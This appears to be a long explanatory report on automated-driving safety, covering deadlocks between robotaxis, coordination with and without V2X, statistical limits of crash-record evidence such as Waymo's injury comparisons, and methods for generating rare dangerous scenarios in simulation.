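On Roach, STCLocker found many more confirmed deadlocks than the best alternative. On OpenCDA, it found only about 1.7 times as many, and most of the cases it flagged were false alarms. Cheng and colleagues conclude from the flagged cases that Roach cooperates better than OpenCDA. STCLocker's confirmed totals give little support for this conclusion because they are almost equal for the two. The random search supports it better, with four times as many confirmed deadlocks for OpenCDA as for Roach.

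Communication did not prevent deadlock in one OpenCDA merge. A car slowed down to join a group of cooperating vehicles, the group's leader slowed down to avoid it, and both ended up waiting. The suspected cause is that OpenCDA's hand-written cooperation rules are too sensitive to the order in which the cars make decisions.

These numbers do not show how often deadlocks happen in traffic, because the search creates the conditions for them.

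### Settling the matter without a radio

Human drivers often resolve a narrow-street meeting by watching who hesitates. Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, give each car a number, z, that works in a similar way. A positive value means that the car intends to take one role, such as going first, and a negative value means that it intends to take the other. The two cars' values change according to

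dz_A/dt = −d·z_A + ρ tanh(κ(z_A − z_B))

and the same equation with A and B swapped. The first term pulls A's value back towards zero. The second pushes it away from B's, and the function tanh keeps that push within fixed limits. When ρ is greater than d/(2κ), the push is stronger than the pull, and an undecided pair cannot stay undecided. In the paper's example, all three constants are 3. If time is in seconds, a tiny difference between the two values grows a hundredfold in about 0.3 seconds, and the cars settle near +1 and −1.

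Exact equality would still leave both cars at zero, but sensor noise and small differences in position prevent that. The noise acts like a single coin toss that both cars respond to.

Each car estimates the other's value by comparing the other car's observed movement with the movement that each possible manoeuvre would produce, so neither needs to transmit its value. If the other car starts to pull into a side gap, the ego vehicle's value rises and it drives through.

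Qi and colleagues tested this in a simulated narrow street with a side gap. Some cars committed in advance to one of the two good outcomes. Others followed a rule that gives priority to whichever car is closer to the contested stretch. They ran each combination of strategies 100 times.

| Pairing | Meetings resolved |
|---|---|
| Both committed to the same outcome | 100% |
| Committed to opposite outcomes | 0% |
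| Rule-following car and committed car | 48–65% |
| Two rule-following cars | 76% |
| Opinion-guided car with any of the four types | 100% |

The 76% result shows that a simple convention can fail even when both cars follow it. When the cars were almost equally close, noise and delay could make them disagree about which was closer. A convention works only if both cars measure the relevant facts in the same way.

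The perfect score is encouraging, but a method that failed in 3% of meetings would still succeed in all 100 about 5% of the time. The guarantee behind it covers only two cars choosing between two roles. It also assumes that both cars know which outcomes are acceptable and that the other car will play its part in one of them. A car that has stopped after a collision and is waiting for a technician doesn't meet that last assumption. In a larger simulation, ten cars all reached their destinations, but the researchers assumed that each would meet only one other at a time. Neither the guarantee nor the simulation covers the three-way meeting in Austin.

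### Letting a roadside unit overrule the cars

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *COSAFE*, give the decision to a roadside unit, a computer with its own sensors and a radio link to nearby automated cars. Each car sends its position, its planned trajectory and a processed view of its surroundings. CoSafe then works as follows:

1. The unit combines these views with its own and predicts how everyone will move over the next three seconds.
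2. It looks for likely collisions, missed stop signals, loops in the wait-for graph and stalled cars.
3. For each car whose plan is unsafe, it generates several alternatives and searches for a compatible combination. When two paths cross, the car that would get there first has priority, and the unit remembers this so that the order does not flip.
4. It sends the chosen trajectories to the unsafe cars, which follow them. The other cars keep their own plans. If no better combination is available, all the unsafe cars brake.

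The researchers tested seven driving systems on 46 simulated routes. Each route had two to eight automated cars, along with ordinary vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. CoSafe cut total violations across the seven systems from 492 to 60, or by 87.8%. Two systems that crashed very often, UniAD and VAD, account for more than half of the original total. If each system counts equally, the average reduction is about 85%. Collisions fell by 92% and deadlocks by 68%.

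For three of the systems, the researchers also tested ARGUS, a safety layer that takes over each car separately. The table shows the total results for those three.

| Safety layer | Collisions | Deadlocks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 296 | 14 |
| ARGUS, each car separately | 61 | 40 |
| CoSafe | 20 | 8 |

ARGUS prevented most of the collisions but almost tripled the deadlocks. This is the clearest measurement of how individual caution can block a road, although some of the increase may come from cars that would otherwise have crashed before they could get stuck. VAD alone had 133 collisions and one deadlock, and even CoSafe raised its deadlocks to five. Wang and colleagues explain that some cars were already too close for any forward path to work, and CoSafe cannot tell a car to reverse. It would therefore fail when two cars meet on a narrow street and one has to back up.

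The joint choice made a large difference in further tests on one system, TCP. TCP had 21 collisions without a safety layer and two with CoSafe. When each unsafe car picked its own best alternative, there were 82 collisions. Random waiting, in which a car in conflict might brake for one to eight time steps, led to 26 collisions and raised the number of deadlocks from four to eight. Random waiting is therefore much less reliable in busy traffic than in the two-car calculation.

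To keep the whole scene safe, CoSafe needs accurate perception and prediction, and cars that follow their assigned paths closely. The connected cars must also send compatible data, receive replies in time and follow them. Human drivers and unconnected cars do none of this, so the unit has to predict their movements and plan around them. About one in six of its interventions was unnecessary by the researchers' measure.

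The system still helped when cars on the same route ran three different driving systems. Violations fell from 79 to 17, which suggests that the cars don't need the same planner as long as they accept the same instructions.

### Should automated cars have to communicate?

The argument for V2X is that cars need to share very little information to solve the narrow-street problem. If each car broadcasts a random number and the car with the higher number goes first, both can apply the rule without measuring anything. With 32-bit numbers, the chance of a tie is about one in four billion. A roadside unit can also detect traffic around corners, which neither car can do alone.

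Delay reduces the benefit of communication but need not eliminate it. In the TCP tests, violations fell from 34 to three with perfect communication, eight with a delay of 250 milliseconds and 12 with a delay of 500 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres in half a second. Losing 30% of the messages left eight violations. The tests delayed or dropped only messages from the roadside unit to the cars.

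**Security** is harder to assess because Wang and colleagues did not test false messages. A car that always claimed the highest number would always go first. A compromised roadside unit could do more damage, since cars in the scheme follow its trajectories. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said every connected vehicle brings some cyber risk. Robotaxis already have data links to their operators, so V2X would add to an existing risk.

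Communication between vehicles is less useful when only some of them are equipped for it. If 10% of vehicles have the equipment and they meet at random, only 1% of meetings involve two equipped vehicles. If 50% have it, 25% of meetings do. Meetings between robotaxis are a special case because a few companies run nearly all robotaxis. In Austin, an agreement between Waymo, Zoox and Tesla would cover the kind of meeting filmed in October.

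The system also needs a rule for conflicting instructions. Suppose the roadside unit tells a car to go, but the car's own filter detects a cyclist and brakes. If the car must obey the unit, a mistake by the unit can injure the cyclist, but if the car can override it, the other cars may be following a plan that no longer works. The cooperative safety filter has a similar weakness, because its guarantee depends on every car doing its part. The sensible design is to use messages to set who goes first, while always allowing each car to brake. This protects the cyclist, but it means that no roadside unit can guarantee that the cars will avoid deadlock.

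Cars that coordinate without radio avoid most of these problems and can also respond to human drivers, but their movements can be ambiguous. A car that creeps forward may be claiming the road or just trying to see past a van. The results so far favour building planners that can work out which car yields by observation alone, then adding communication where it is available. Makers could also agree on a few conventions, such as which car reverses, and on a fallback for when neither car clearly has priority.

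### When every car stops for the same reason

Automated cars can also block city streets without waiting for one another. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic signals, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

Waymo said a few days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The outage caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog left some cars waiting, though Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It said it would adapt them to the fleet's current size and give the cars information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively.

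We can't calculate a success rate from the 7,000 crossings without knowing how many cars got stuck. Still, the explanation fits how queues behave. Suppose a fleet has 300 cars, each with a 1% chance of needing help in any ten minutes, and the remote staff can answer ten requests a minute. Normally, about three cars request help in ten minutes and none waits long. If a power cut makes all 300 request help within ten minutes, the staff answer 100, leaving 200 waiting. The last car waits another 20 minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction, and may reach another dark signal one block later.

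Each car's request for help is reasonable on its own, but it is a mistake to size the support team as if cars needed help independently. More staff would shorten the queue, but a fleet can grow faster than its support team. Letting cars decide for themselves would remove the queue, but also a check at junctions where human drivers may be confused about whose turn it is.

A shared cause can also come from outside the driving software. Fortune reports that a prankster in San Francisco got 50 Waymos ordered to the same street. The street would be full even if every car drove perfectly. Only the dispatch system, which sends cars to passengers, could prevent this, by limiting how many go to one place.

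Identical software makes repairs easier. An expert interviewed by KTVU said that once Waymo's engineers have fixed a problem, they can update every vehicle in the fleet immediately. Many recalls of automated cars work the same way. But a faulty update can spread just as quickly. Using several makers' planners in one city reduces the chance that a single fault will stop every robotaxi, but cars that don't share conventions will then meet more often.

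## How much driving would show that a planner is safe enough?

A planner's record on the road is the most direct evidence of its safety. But serious crashes are rare, so a fleet that has never had one may not have driven far enough for one to be likely.

### What a record without deaths shows

Suppose that deaths occur at an average rate of λ per mile and that every mile carries the same independent risk. The probability of driving n miles without a death is then about

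e^(−λn)

If λ is high enough to make this probability less than 5%, a clean record would be surprising. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit on the rate:

λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

The statistical rule of three implies that a planner with no deaths in 100 million miles could still have a true rate of three deaths per 100 million miles, nearly three times the US average.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the research organisation RAND, calculates how far a fleet must drive without a death to show that it is no worse than the US average. The US rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the fleet would need to drive 275 million miles. The report estimates that this would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Waymo now drives over 4 million miles a week, which would cover the distance in about 16 months.

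NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives the latest official fatality rate as 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which raises the requirement to 294 million miles. The benchmark is uncertain, since the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 1.12 for the same six months, which would lower the requirement to 267 million miles.

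One death raises the upper limit on the fleet's death rate from 3/n to 4.7/n, where n is the number of miles driven, and two deaths raise it to 6.3/n. To show a rate no higher than 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet would need to drive 465 million miles if there were one death, or 617 million if there were two.

### Showing a 20% improvement

It takes much more driving to show that a planner is somewhat better than human drivers. If H is the human death rate and the planner's true rate is lower by a fraction A, the planner should have AHn fewer deaths over n miles. Random variation in its own count is about √((1 − A)Hn). For 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the difference has to be about 2.49 times that variation, which gives

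n = 2.49² (1 − A) / (A²H)

Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 11 billion miles of driving to show a 20% improvement on the 2013 rate. At the 2026 rate, it would take 12 billion miles, or 58 years of driving at 4 million miles a week. Showing a 5% improvement would take about 230 billion miles, because the distance needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the improvement.

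Large improvements take less driving to detect. A planner with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would need to drive about 620 million miles to show the improvement. This figure is calculated from exact probabilities because the formula is unreliable when it predicts only a few deaths.

Injuries are much more common than deaths. At the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 161 million miles are enough to detect a 20% improvement. A fleet's driving record can therefore provide strong evidence about injuries and almost none about deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety before release by test driving alone and would need other methods, such as simulations that produce rare hazards more often.

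### Why the simple count can mislead

The calculation assumes that one unchanging planner drives all the miles. Suppose a company releases a new version every six weeks, and each one drives 24 million miles. If nobody dies in that distance, the upper limit is 12.5 deaths per 100 million miles, about 12 times the national rate. Waymo pools all its driverless miles because splitting them by software version would make the results less certain. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect, but it can hide a bad update. At Waymo's average rate, 24 million miles produce about 16 injury crashes. An update that raised the number to 20 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

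Human and robotaxi crash rates also have to come from similar roads to be comparable. The national death rate includes motorways and country roads, while robotaxis have mostly driven on city streets. Even among cities, Waymo's estimates of the human injury-crash rate range from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. A fleet that moved from San Francisco to Phoenix could seem to become safer without any change to its planner.

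Raw crash counts for human drivers and driverless cars are not comparable, because the two groups report crashes differently. Human drivers leave many crashes unreported, including an estimated 32% of injury crashes, while operators of driverless cars have had to report even slight contact to NHTSA. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, reviewed 736 of these driverless-car reports and judged that in 78% of them, a reasonable person would not have called the police. Counts from before and after June 2025 are not comparable either, because NHTSA raised the reporting threshold for property damage that month.

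Crashes may not be independent when every car runs the same software. The San Francisco power cut showed how one cause can affect a whole fleet. Suppose a rare storm arrives once every five years on average and makes a planner misread the road in many cars at once, killing 20 people. The average is four deaths a year. If the deaths were independent, only 2% of years would pass without one, but with these storms 82% do. When deaths come in groups of m, the upper limit on the death rate after n miles without a death is 3m/n. For groups of 20, the 294 million miles needed become 5.9 billion.

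### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. About 92 million were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. It builds this benchmark as follows:

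1. It takes police crash records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways.
2. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since dense districts usually have higher crash rates.
3. For injury crashes, it allows for the 32% that go unreported, which raises the human rate by 47%. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.
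4. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a fleet's own record counts each of its vehicles that crashes.

In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing a fleet with the lower figure would make the fleet look much worse than it is. The US average that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used for Gigaflow, one crash per 829,000 km, appears to count crashes rather than crashed vehicles. The rate for crashed vehicles would be about one per 490,000 km.

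The table shows Waymo's results, with 95% intervals calculated from its counts. All the rows below the first three are crashes with an injury.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
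| Vehicles colliding at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–99.7% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

These intervals are calculated as if the human benchmark were exact, so they understate the uncertainty. They are still narrow enough to rule out chance as the explanation for the reduction. The reduction is smallest for front-to-rear crashes, where a car can do little about a driver who runs into it from behind.

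Waymo does not report deaths separately and acknowledges that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, through 2024. By the rule of three, the upper limit is therefore six deaths per 100 million miles.

The latest figures come from a company update, but Waymo developed the method in peer-reviewed papers. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.1 million miles. A later paper covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes and 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

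Insurance claims offer a check that does not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with people driving newer cars. The insurer Swiss Re led the study with Waymo.

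### What an independent count found

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, compared crashes of Waymo's driverless cars from 2021 to 2024 with police-reported human crashes in the same urban areas. They excluded freeways. They also removed Waymo crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported, rather than adding unreported crashes to the human total. They kept the doubtful cases, which biases the comparison against Waymo.

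| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Difference from human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | −68% | −75% to −60% |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | −81% | −89% to −68% |
| Hit another vehicle from behind | 2 | −91% | −98% to −63% |
| Hit from behind | 13 | −40% | −65% to +3% |
| Side or angled impact | 23 | −61% | −74% to −41% |
| Single vehicle | 4 | −85% | −94% to −60% |
| Pedestrian | 1 | −76% | −97% to +69% |
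| Cyclist | 3 | +19% | −62% to +269% |

The overall reduction is clear, but this study is too small to give conclusive results for pedestrians and cyclists. It also relies on Waymo's own mileage figures, as every comparison of Waymo's crash rate must.

The estimated benefit depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco are involved in 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use an IIHS figure of 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains only a factor of about 1.5 in this gap. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because Waymo gives extra weight to the dense districts where it drives, while the IIHS figure averages a larger urban area.

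A comparison deliberately unfavorable to Waymo shows roughly how much this could matter. Across all locations, Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and the IIHS human rate is 1.49. Waymo's rate is still 55% lower, even though its count includes injuries too minor for a police report. The 82% figure is therefore less certain than its narrow interval suggests, but the conclusion that Waymo has fewer injury crashes is fairly secure.

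### Objections and replies

A driverless car often has nobody inside who could be hurt. Teoh and colleagues found no occupants in 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined driverless crashes that involved at least a visible injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Someone was injured in 28% of them, compared with 66% of similar crashes with human drivers. When the driverless car was occupied, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in injury rates.

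Waymo replies that its injury count includes people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. The fall in airbag crashes is almost the same as the fall in injury crashes, which is good evidence that empty cars don't explain most of the benefit, though they probably explain some of the reduction in injuries.

Critics also object to comparing a machine with the average human driver, because that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog (2026), a transport news site, calls this standard "way too low". Teoh and colleagues warn that beating the average does not make a fleet "safe". Waymo defends the comparison as a measure of its effect on current roads. In some simulations it uses an attentive, sober driver as the standard, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles they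 drive.

Robotaxis could also add traffic, which would offset some of the benefit. But at 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, Waymo would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile it replaced before the total number of injury crashes rose.

Waymo's results may not carry over to other places. For example, none of the cities in its comparison gets much snow. IIHS president David Harkey called Waymo's cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

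### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

Calculating a crash rate requires data on both crashes and miles driven. US operators have to report crashes to NHTSA, but no national rule requires them to report mileage, and most companies other than Waymo publish little or no mileage data.

Tesla has released some weekly mileage totals, but apparently no one has published a comparison of its driverless crashes with its miles, matched by city and date. Such a comparison could soon provide useful evidence about injuries. By Waymo's Austin benchmark, human drivers would have about 14 injury crashes in ten weeks if they drove at Tesla's October rate in that city. Evidence about deaths would take much longer, because even at its highest weekly total of 558,000 miles, Tesla would need about ten years to drive 294 million miles.

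A person supervises Tesla's driver-assistance systems, so their crashes can't substitute for data on planners that drive unsupervised. Tesla accounts for most federal reports of driver-assistance crashes, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this more to the size of its fleet than to a higher risk per mile.

Teoh and colleagues counted 53 reported crashes involving Zoox vehicles from 2021 to 2024, ten of them possibly serious enough for a police report. Their data do not identify any of the vehicles as driverless, and they could not calculate a crash rate without mileage. Chinese operators such as Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide do not appear to have published crash rates with a matching human benchmark, and the US reporting rules do not cover their driving in China.

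Jang compares the mix of crashes, which doesn't require mileage. In rear-end crashes with an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, driverless cars hit another vehicle 0.12 times for each time another vehicle hit them (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23). For human drivers, the ratio is one. Excluding Waymo, the driverless ratio is 0.14, with a wider interval of zero to 0.45.

Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, as in an unprotected left turn, made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, between 0.23 and 0.46 times as large. A language model classified these crashes from the operators' descriptions. A rougher check without the model also found a smaller share in most comparisons, but not after Jang weighted the human crashes to match driverless conditions. A smaller share does not prove a lower rate of these crashes, because the share also falls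 if an operator has more crashes of other kinds.

### How often automated cars meet each other

Nearly all the traffic around these fleets has been human, so their crash records say little about encounters between automated cars. Suppose N automated cars drive around the same area and any two are equally likely to meet. The number of possible pairs is

N(N − 1) / 2

A fleet of 100 cars contains 4,950 pairs of cars, and a fleet of 200 contains 19,900. Doubling the fleet doubles its mileage but produces about four times as many encounters between its cars, so encounters per mile double. There are also about eight times as many groups of three, like the one in the Austin standoff.

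A growing fleet has therefore had few encounters compared with the number it will have. In the example below, the fleet doubles every year and each car drives 50,000 miles a year.

| Year | Cars | Miles driven | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2.5 million | 1,225 |
| 2 | 100 | 5 million | 4,950 |
| 3 | 200 | 10 million | 19,900 |
| 4 | 400 | 20 million | 79,800 |

The fleet drives only slightly farther in the fourth year than in the first three combined, but its cars meet about three times as often. If the service area doubled along with the fleet, encounters per mile would stay roughly the same. But cars that gather at stations and stadiums will meet more often than this calculation suggests.

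When a second company starts driving in a city, the first company's earlier miles there include no encounters with the newcomer's cars, even if it has driven millions. If each company has 200 cars, there are immediately 40,000 pairs of cars from different makers that could meet.

The rule of three requires the number of these encounters, which operators do not appear to publish. Suppose one in every 10,000 of Waymo's miles included a real negotiation with another automated car, such as a merge or a meeting on a narrow street. That would be about 27,000 encounters. Even if none caused an injury, the upper limit on the risk would be one injury crash per 9,000 encounters. With ten times as many automated cars in the same area, this limit would equal one such crash every nine million miles, about a sixth of Waymo's current injury-crash rate. The true risk may be far lower, but the mileage total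 is not enough to establish that.

The crash record contains a few collisions between automated cars. Teoh and colleagues mention two minor sideswipes between Cruise cars in April and May 2023, and two Waymos touched in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's method would count both cars in such a collision, but its published crash types do not separate automated cars from other vehicles. If two cars block a street without touching, that does not count as a crash, so a fleet could improve its crash rate while causing more deadlocks.

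## How can rare dangerous situations be produced on purpose?

A fleet can drive for years before it meets a particular kind of dangerous situation often enough for engineers to measure the risk. Engineers therefore create these situations, mostly in simulation. They do this either to find failures they can fix or to estimate how often failures would happen on the road, and a method that suits one purpose can be useless for the other.

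Suppose a program tries 10,000 versions of a cut-in, in which another car moves into the ego vehicle's lane at close range, and 300 end in a crash. Engineers can study those 300 crashes, but they can't take 3% as the crash rate for real cut-ins, because the program searched for dangerous versions and real drivers may almost never cut in that way.

### Searching for failures

A scenario is a traffic situation described precisely enough to repeat. For a cut-in, a tester can vary the gap, both cars' speeds and the duration of the lane change. The simplest search tries random values. A guided search, like the earlier one for deadlocks, keeps the runs that came closest to a failure and varies them again.

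*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) used a guided search to test Apollo 7.0, Baidu's driving software. Apollo's planner consists of rules and optimisers, so the researchers could base the tests on its code. The code sorts driving into 14 types of situation, such as following a lane or stopping at a stop sign, with 80 possible transitions between them. The tests combined 30 of these transitions with 32 behaviours of one other vehicle.

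In 20,635 tests, there were 520 hazardous results, which were traced to 15 causes. At most 113 were collisions. In the rest, the car stopped and never moved off, or failed to complete its journey or an emergency manoeuvre.

One of these failures happened at stop signs. Apollo stops the car by placing an imaginary wall in front of it, and removes the wall only while it classifies the situation as a stop-sign stop. If the car had to find a new route after its front had crossed the stop line, Apollo switched to ordinary lane following, so the wall stayed in place and the car remained stopped.

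The researchers patched four of the 15 causes, and those failures disappeared without apparent side effects. In a nine-hour comparison, SafePlanner found ten distinct faults and random testing found four. This is good evidence that the search works on Apollo, but it may work less well on a learned planner, whose code contains no such list of situations.

### The most likely way to crash

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable path to a failure, because a search for any crash may find one that requires absurd behaviour. A program separate from the planner controls the random parts of the simulation, such as a pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors, and learns to cause a failure with as little unusual behaviour as possible. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) demonstrated the method on an aircraft collision avoidance system.

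Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied this to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. They gave the second program these rewards:

- −log(1 + M) at each step, where M measures how far the movements and sensor errors are from their expected values, in standard deviations
- 0 when the car hits a pedestrian
- −10,000 − 1,000 × the remaining distance if time runs out without a collision

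The car's software ignored anyone who was not yet in the road, and the program exploited this to cause collisions.

The reward only approximates probability. It gives one step at three standard deviations a penalty of log 4, the same as two steps at one standard deviation each. Under the normal distribution that the researchers assumed, the two small deviations are about 33 times as likely. Their model also assumes that pedestrians hold their course on average, wherever the car is, so "most likely" means most likely according to a simple model of how people walk.

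Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, identified two further problems with the method, which tends to find crashes that the car could not have avoided and keeps rediscovering the same few types. They found a wider range of failures by adding knowledge about driving to the reward. Lee also describes a version of the method that looks for failures that occur in one system but not another, which could help engineers compare a software update with the software it replaces.

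Reinforcement learning can also train the cars around the ego vehicle to cause crashes. In one experiment in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a network controlled the eight cars nearest the ego vehicle and received a reward of 20 points for each crash. In one case, three cars surrounded the ego vehicle and caused a crash. Engineers can learn little from such a case unless they know whether a better planner would have avoided the crash.

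### Checking that a crash was avoidable

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, a study from November 2026, made avoidability part of each scenario. A language model turns a description, such as "the car ahead brakes hard", into signal temporal logic. A checker returns any errors to the language model for repair. The software then edits an existing traffic scene in four steps:

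1. It changes the other car's movement so that the ego vehicle would be in danger if it did not react.
2. It finds the moment when the attack becomes visible. For braking, this is when the other car has slowed by more than 2 m/s² for 0.4 seconds.
3. It keeps the ego vehicle on its original path for another 0.6 seconds, to allow for reaction time.
4. It looks for a response that avoids a collision, and rejects the scenario if it finds none.

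The order prevents the attacker from adapting to the response. When the researchers calculated both cars' movements together, 41% of the cut-ins hit an ego vehicle that had not reacted, although the description specified only an unsafe gap.

The fourth step has a weakness, because the software uses the attacker's future movements. The researchers therefore added a check in which the ego vehicle simply braked in its lane after the delay. In the main cut-in and braking experiments, this avoided a collision in all 284 scenarios that independent checks had judged valid. It never required braking harder than 2 m/s², so a planner should be able to avoid crashing in these scenarios.

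Zeng and colleagues then tested two learned planners, Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner, with a third planner for reference. They used 100 avoidable scenarios from each of two collections of traffic scenes, nuScenes and CommonRoad, and compared the results with those from the same scenes before editing. They counted a planner as failing if it caused a collision or left the drivable area.

| Scenes | Planner | Failed before editing | Failed after editing | Increase in percentage points (95% interval) |
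|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Diffusion Planner | 0% | 6% | 5 (2–10) |
| nuScenes | Flow Planner | 2% | 17% | 15 (9–21) |
| CommonRoad | Diffusion Planner | 3% | 13% | 10 (3–18) |
| CommonRoad | Flow Planner | 4% | 18% | 15 (5–25) |
| CommonRoad | Reference planner | 1% | 8% | 7 (2–12) |

Almost all the additional failures of the learned planners were collisions with the attacker. But the failure rates depend on how severe the attacks are. When the car ahead had to brake harder, Flow Planner's failure rate on 64 nuScenes cases rose from 13% to 42%. The test can show which planner copes better with a given set of attacks, but not how often either would crash in traffic.

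The language models were less reliable than the rest of the method. Across six models, 152 of 698 attempts produced a valid scenario, compared with 100 of 698 when the models wrote optimisation code instead. The difference was not statistically clear in the comparison the researchers chose in advance. The planner tests appear to have used four specifications the researchers prepared themselves.

Engineers can also train planners on such scenarios. Diffusion Planner failed in 36.8% of a set of critical test scenarios after retraining without critical scenarios, and in 34.0% after retraining with them. When the example responses in the training data also kept a 1.5-second gap to the car ahead, the failure rate fell to 26.7%, but the planner made about 3% less progress in the unedited scenes.

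**Whether a crash counts as avoidable depends on when the check begins.** These checks take the ego vehicle's speed and position at the start of the attack as given. If it was driving too fast past a parked van, the check may classify a crash as unavoidable even though a more careful driver would have prevented it by slowing down earlier. Discarding every such case would hide failures to anticipate danger. An estimate of the total crash rate must also include unavoidable crashes, because they injure people too.

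### Estimating how often failures happen

Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in ordinary traffic, and let I(x) be 1 if the planner crashes in it and 0 if not. The crash probability is

μ = Σ p(x) I(x)

Plain simulation draws n scenarios at their natural frequency and divides the number of crashes by n. The relative error of the result, meaning its standard deviation divided by μ, is

√((1 − μ) / (μn))

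If the crash probability is one in a million, a relative error of 10% requires about 100 million runs.

Importance sampling draws scenarios from another distribution, q(x), in which dangerous ones are more common. It then gives each result a weight:

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

If a scenario is 1,000 times as common in the test as in traffic, a crash in it counts as a thousandth of a crash. The weighted average is correct because

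Σ q(x) w(x) I(x) = Σ p(x) I(x) = μ

If 10% of test runs end in a crash and every crash has the same weight, 0.00001, the relative error after n runs is √(0.9 / (0.1n)). It falls to 10% after 900 runs.

In practice, the weights are rarely equal. The weight of a long drive is the product of one ratio for every decision by every other car. With hundreds of ratios, this product can vary enormously between runs, so a few runs may dominate the result. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) applied importance sampling to single lane changes, where little can vary. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I* (2019) describes finding a good test distribution for complex scenes as an unsolved problem. According to *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024),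 the estimate may also fail to converge to an accurate value if the number of tests is strictly limited.

Another approach, multilevel splitting, runs ordinary simulations, keeps the ones that came closest to a crash, and makes varied copies of them. Repeating this moves the runs towards a crash in stages, and the share of runs kept at each stage is used to estimate the probability of a crash. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) used the results of splitting to build a test distribution. For events with a time to collision of one second or less, plain simulation needed about 100 times as many runs to reach the same precision.

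### How a precise estimate can be far too low

Suppose a planner has a one-in-a-million chance of crashing in a cut-in and a three-in-a-million chance of hitting a cyclist. The engineers know only about the cut-ins, so their test makes cut-in crashes common but leaves cyclist crashes about as rare as they are in traffic.

In 900 runs, the chance of seeing at least one cyclist crash is about 0.3%. The engineers will almost certainly report a crash probability of about one in a million, with a relative error of about 10%, when the true probability is four times as high. If a cyclist crash occurs, its weight of about one raises the estimate to more than one in 1,000. If the engineers repeated the 900-run test an enormous number of times, their estimates would average out to the true probability, but they run it only once.

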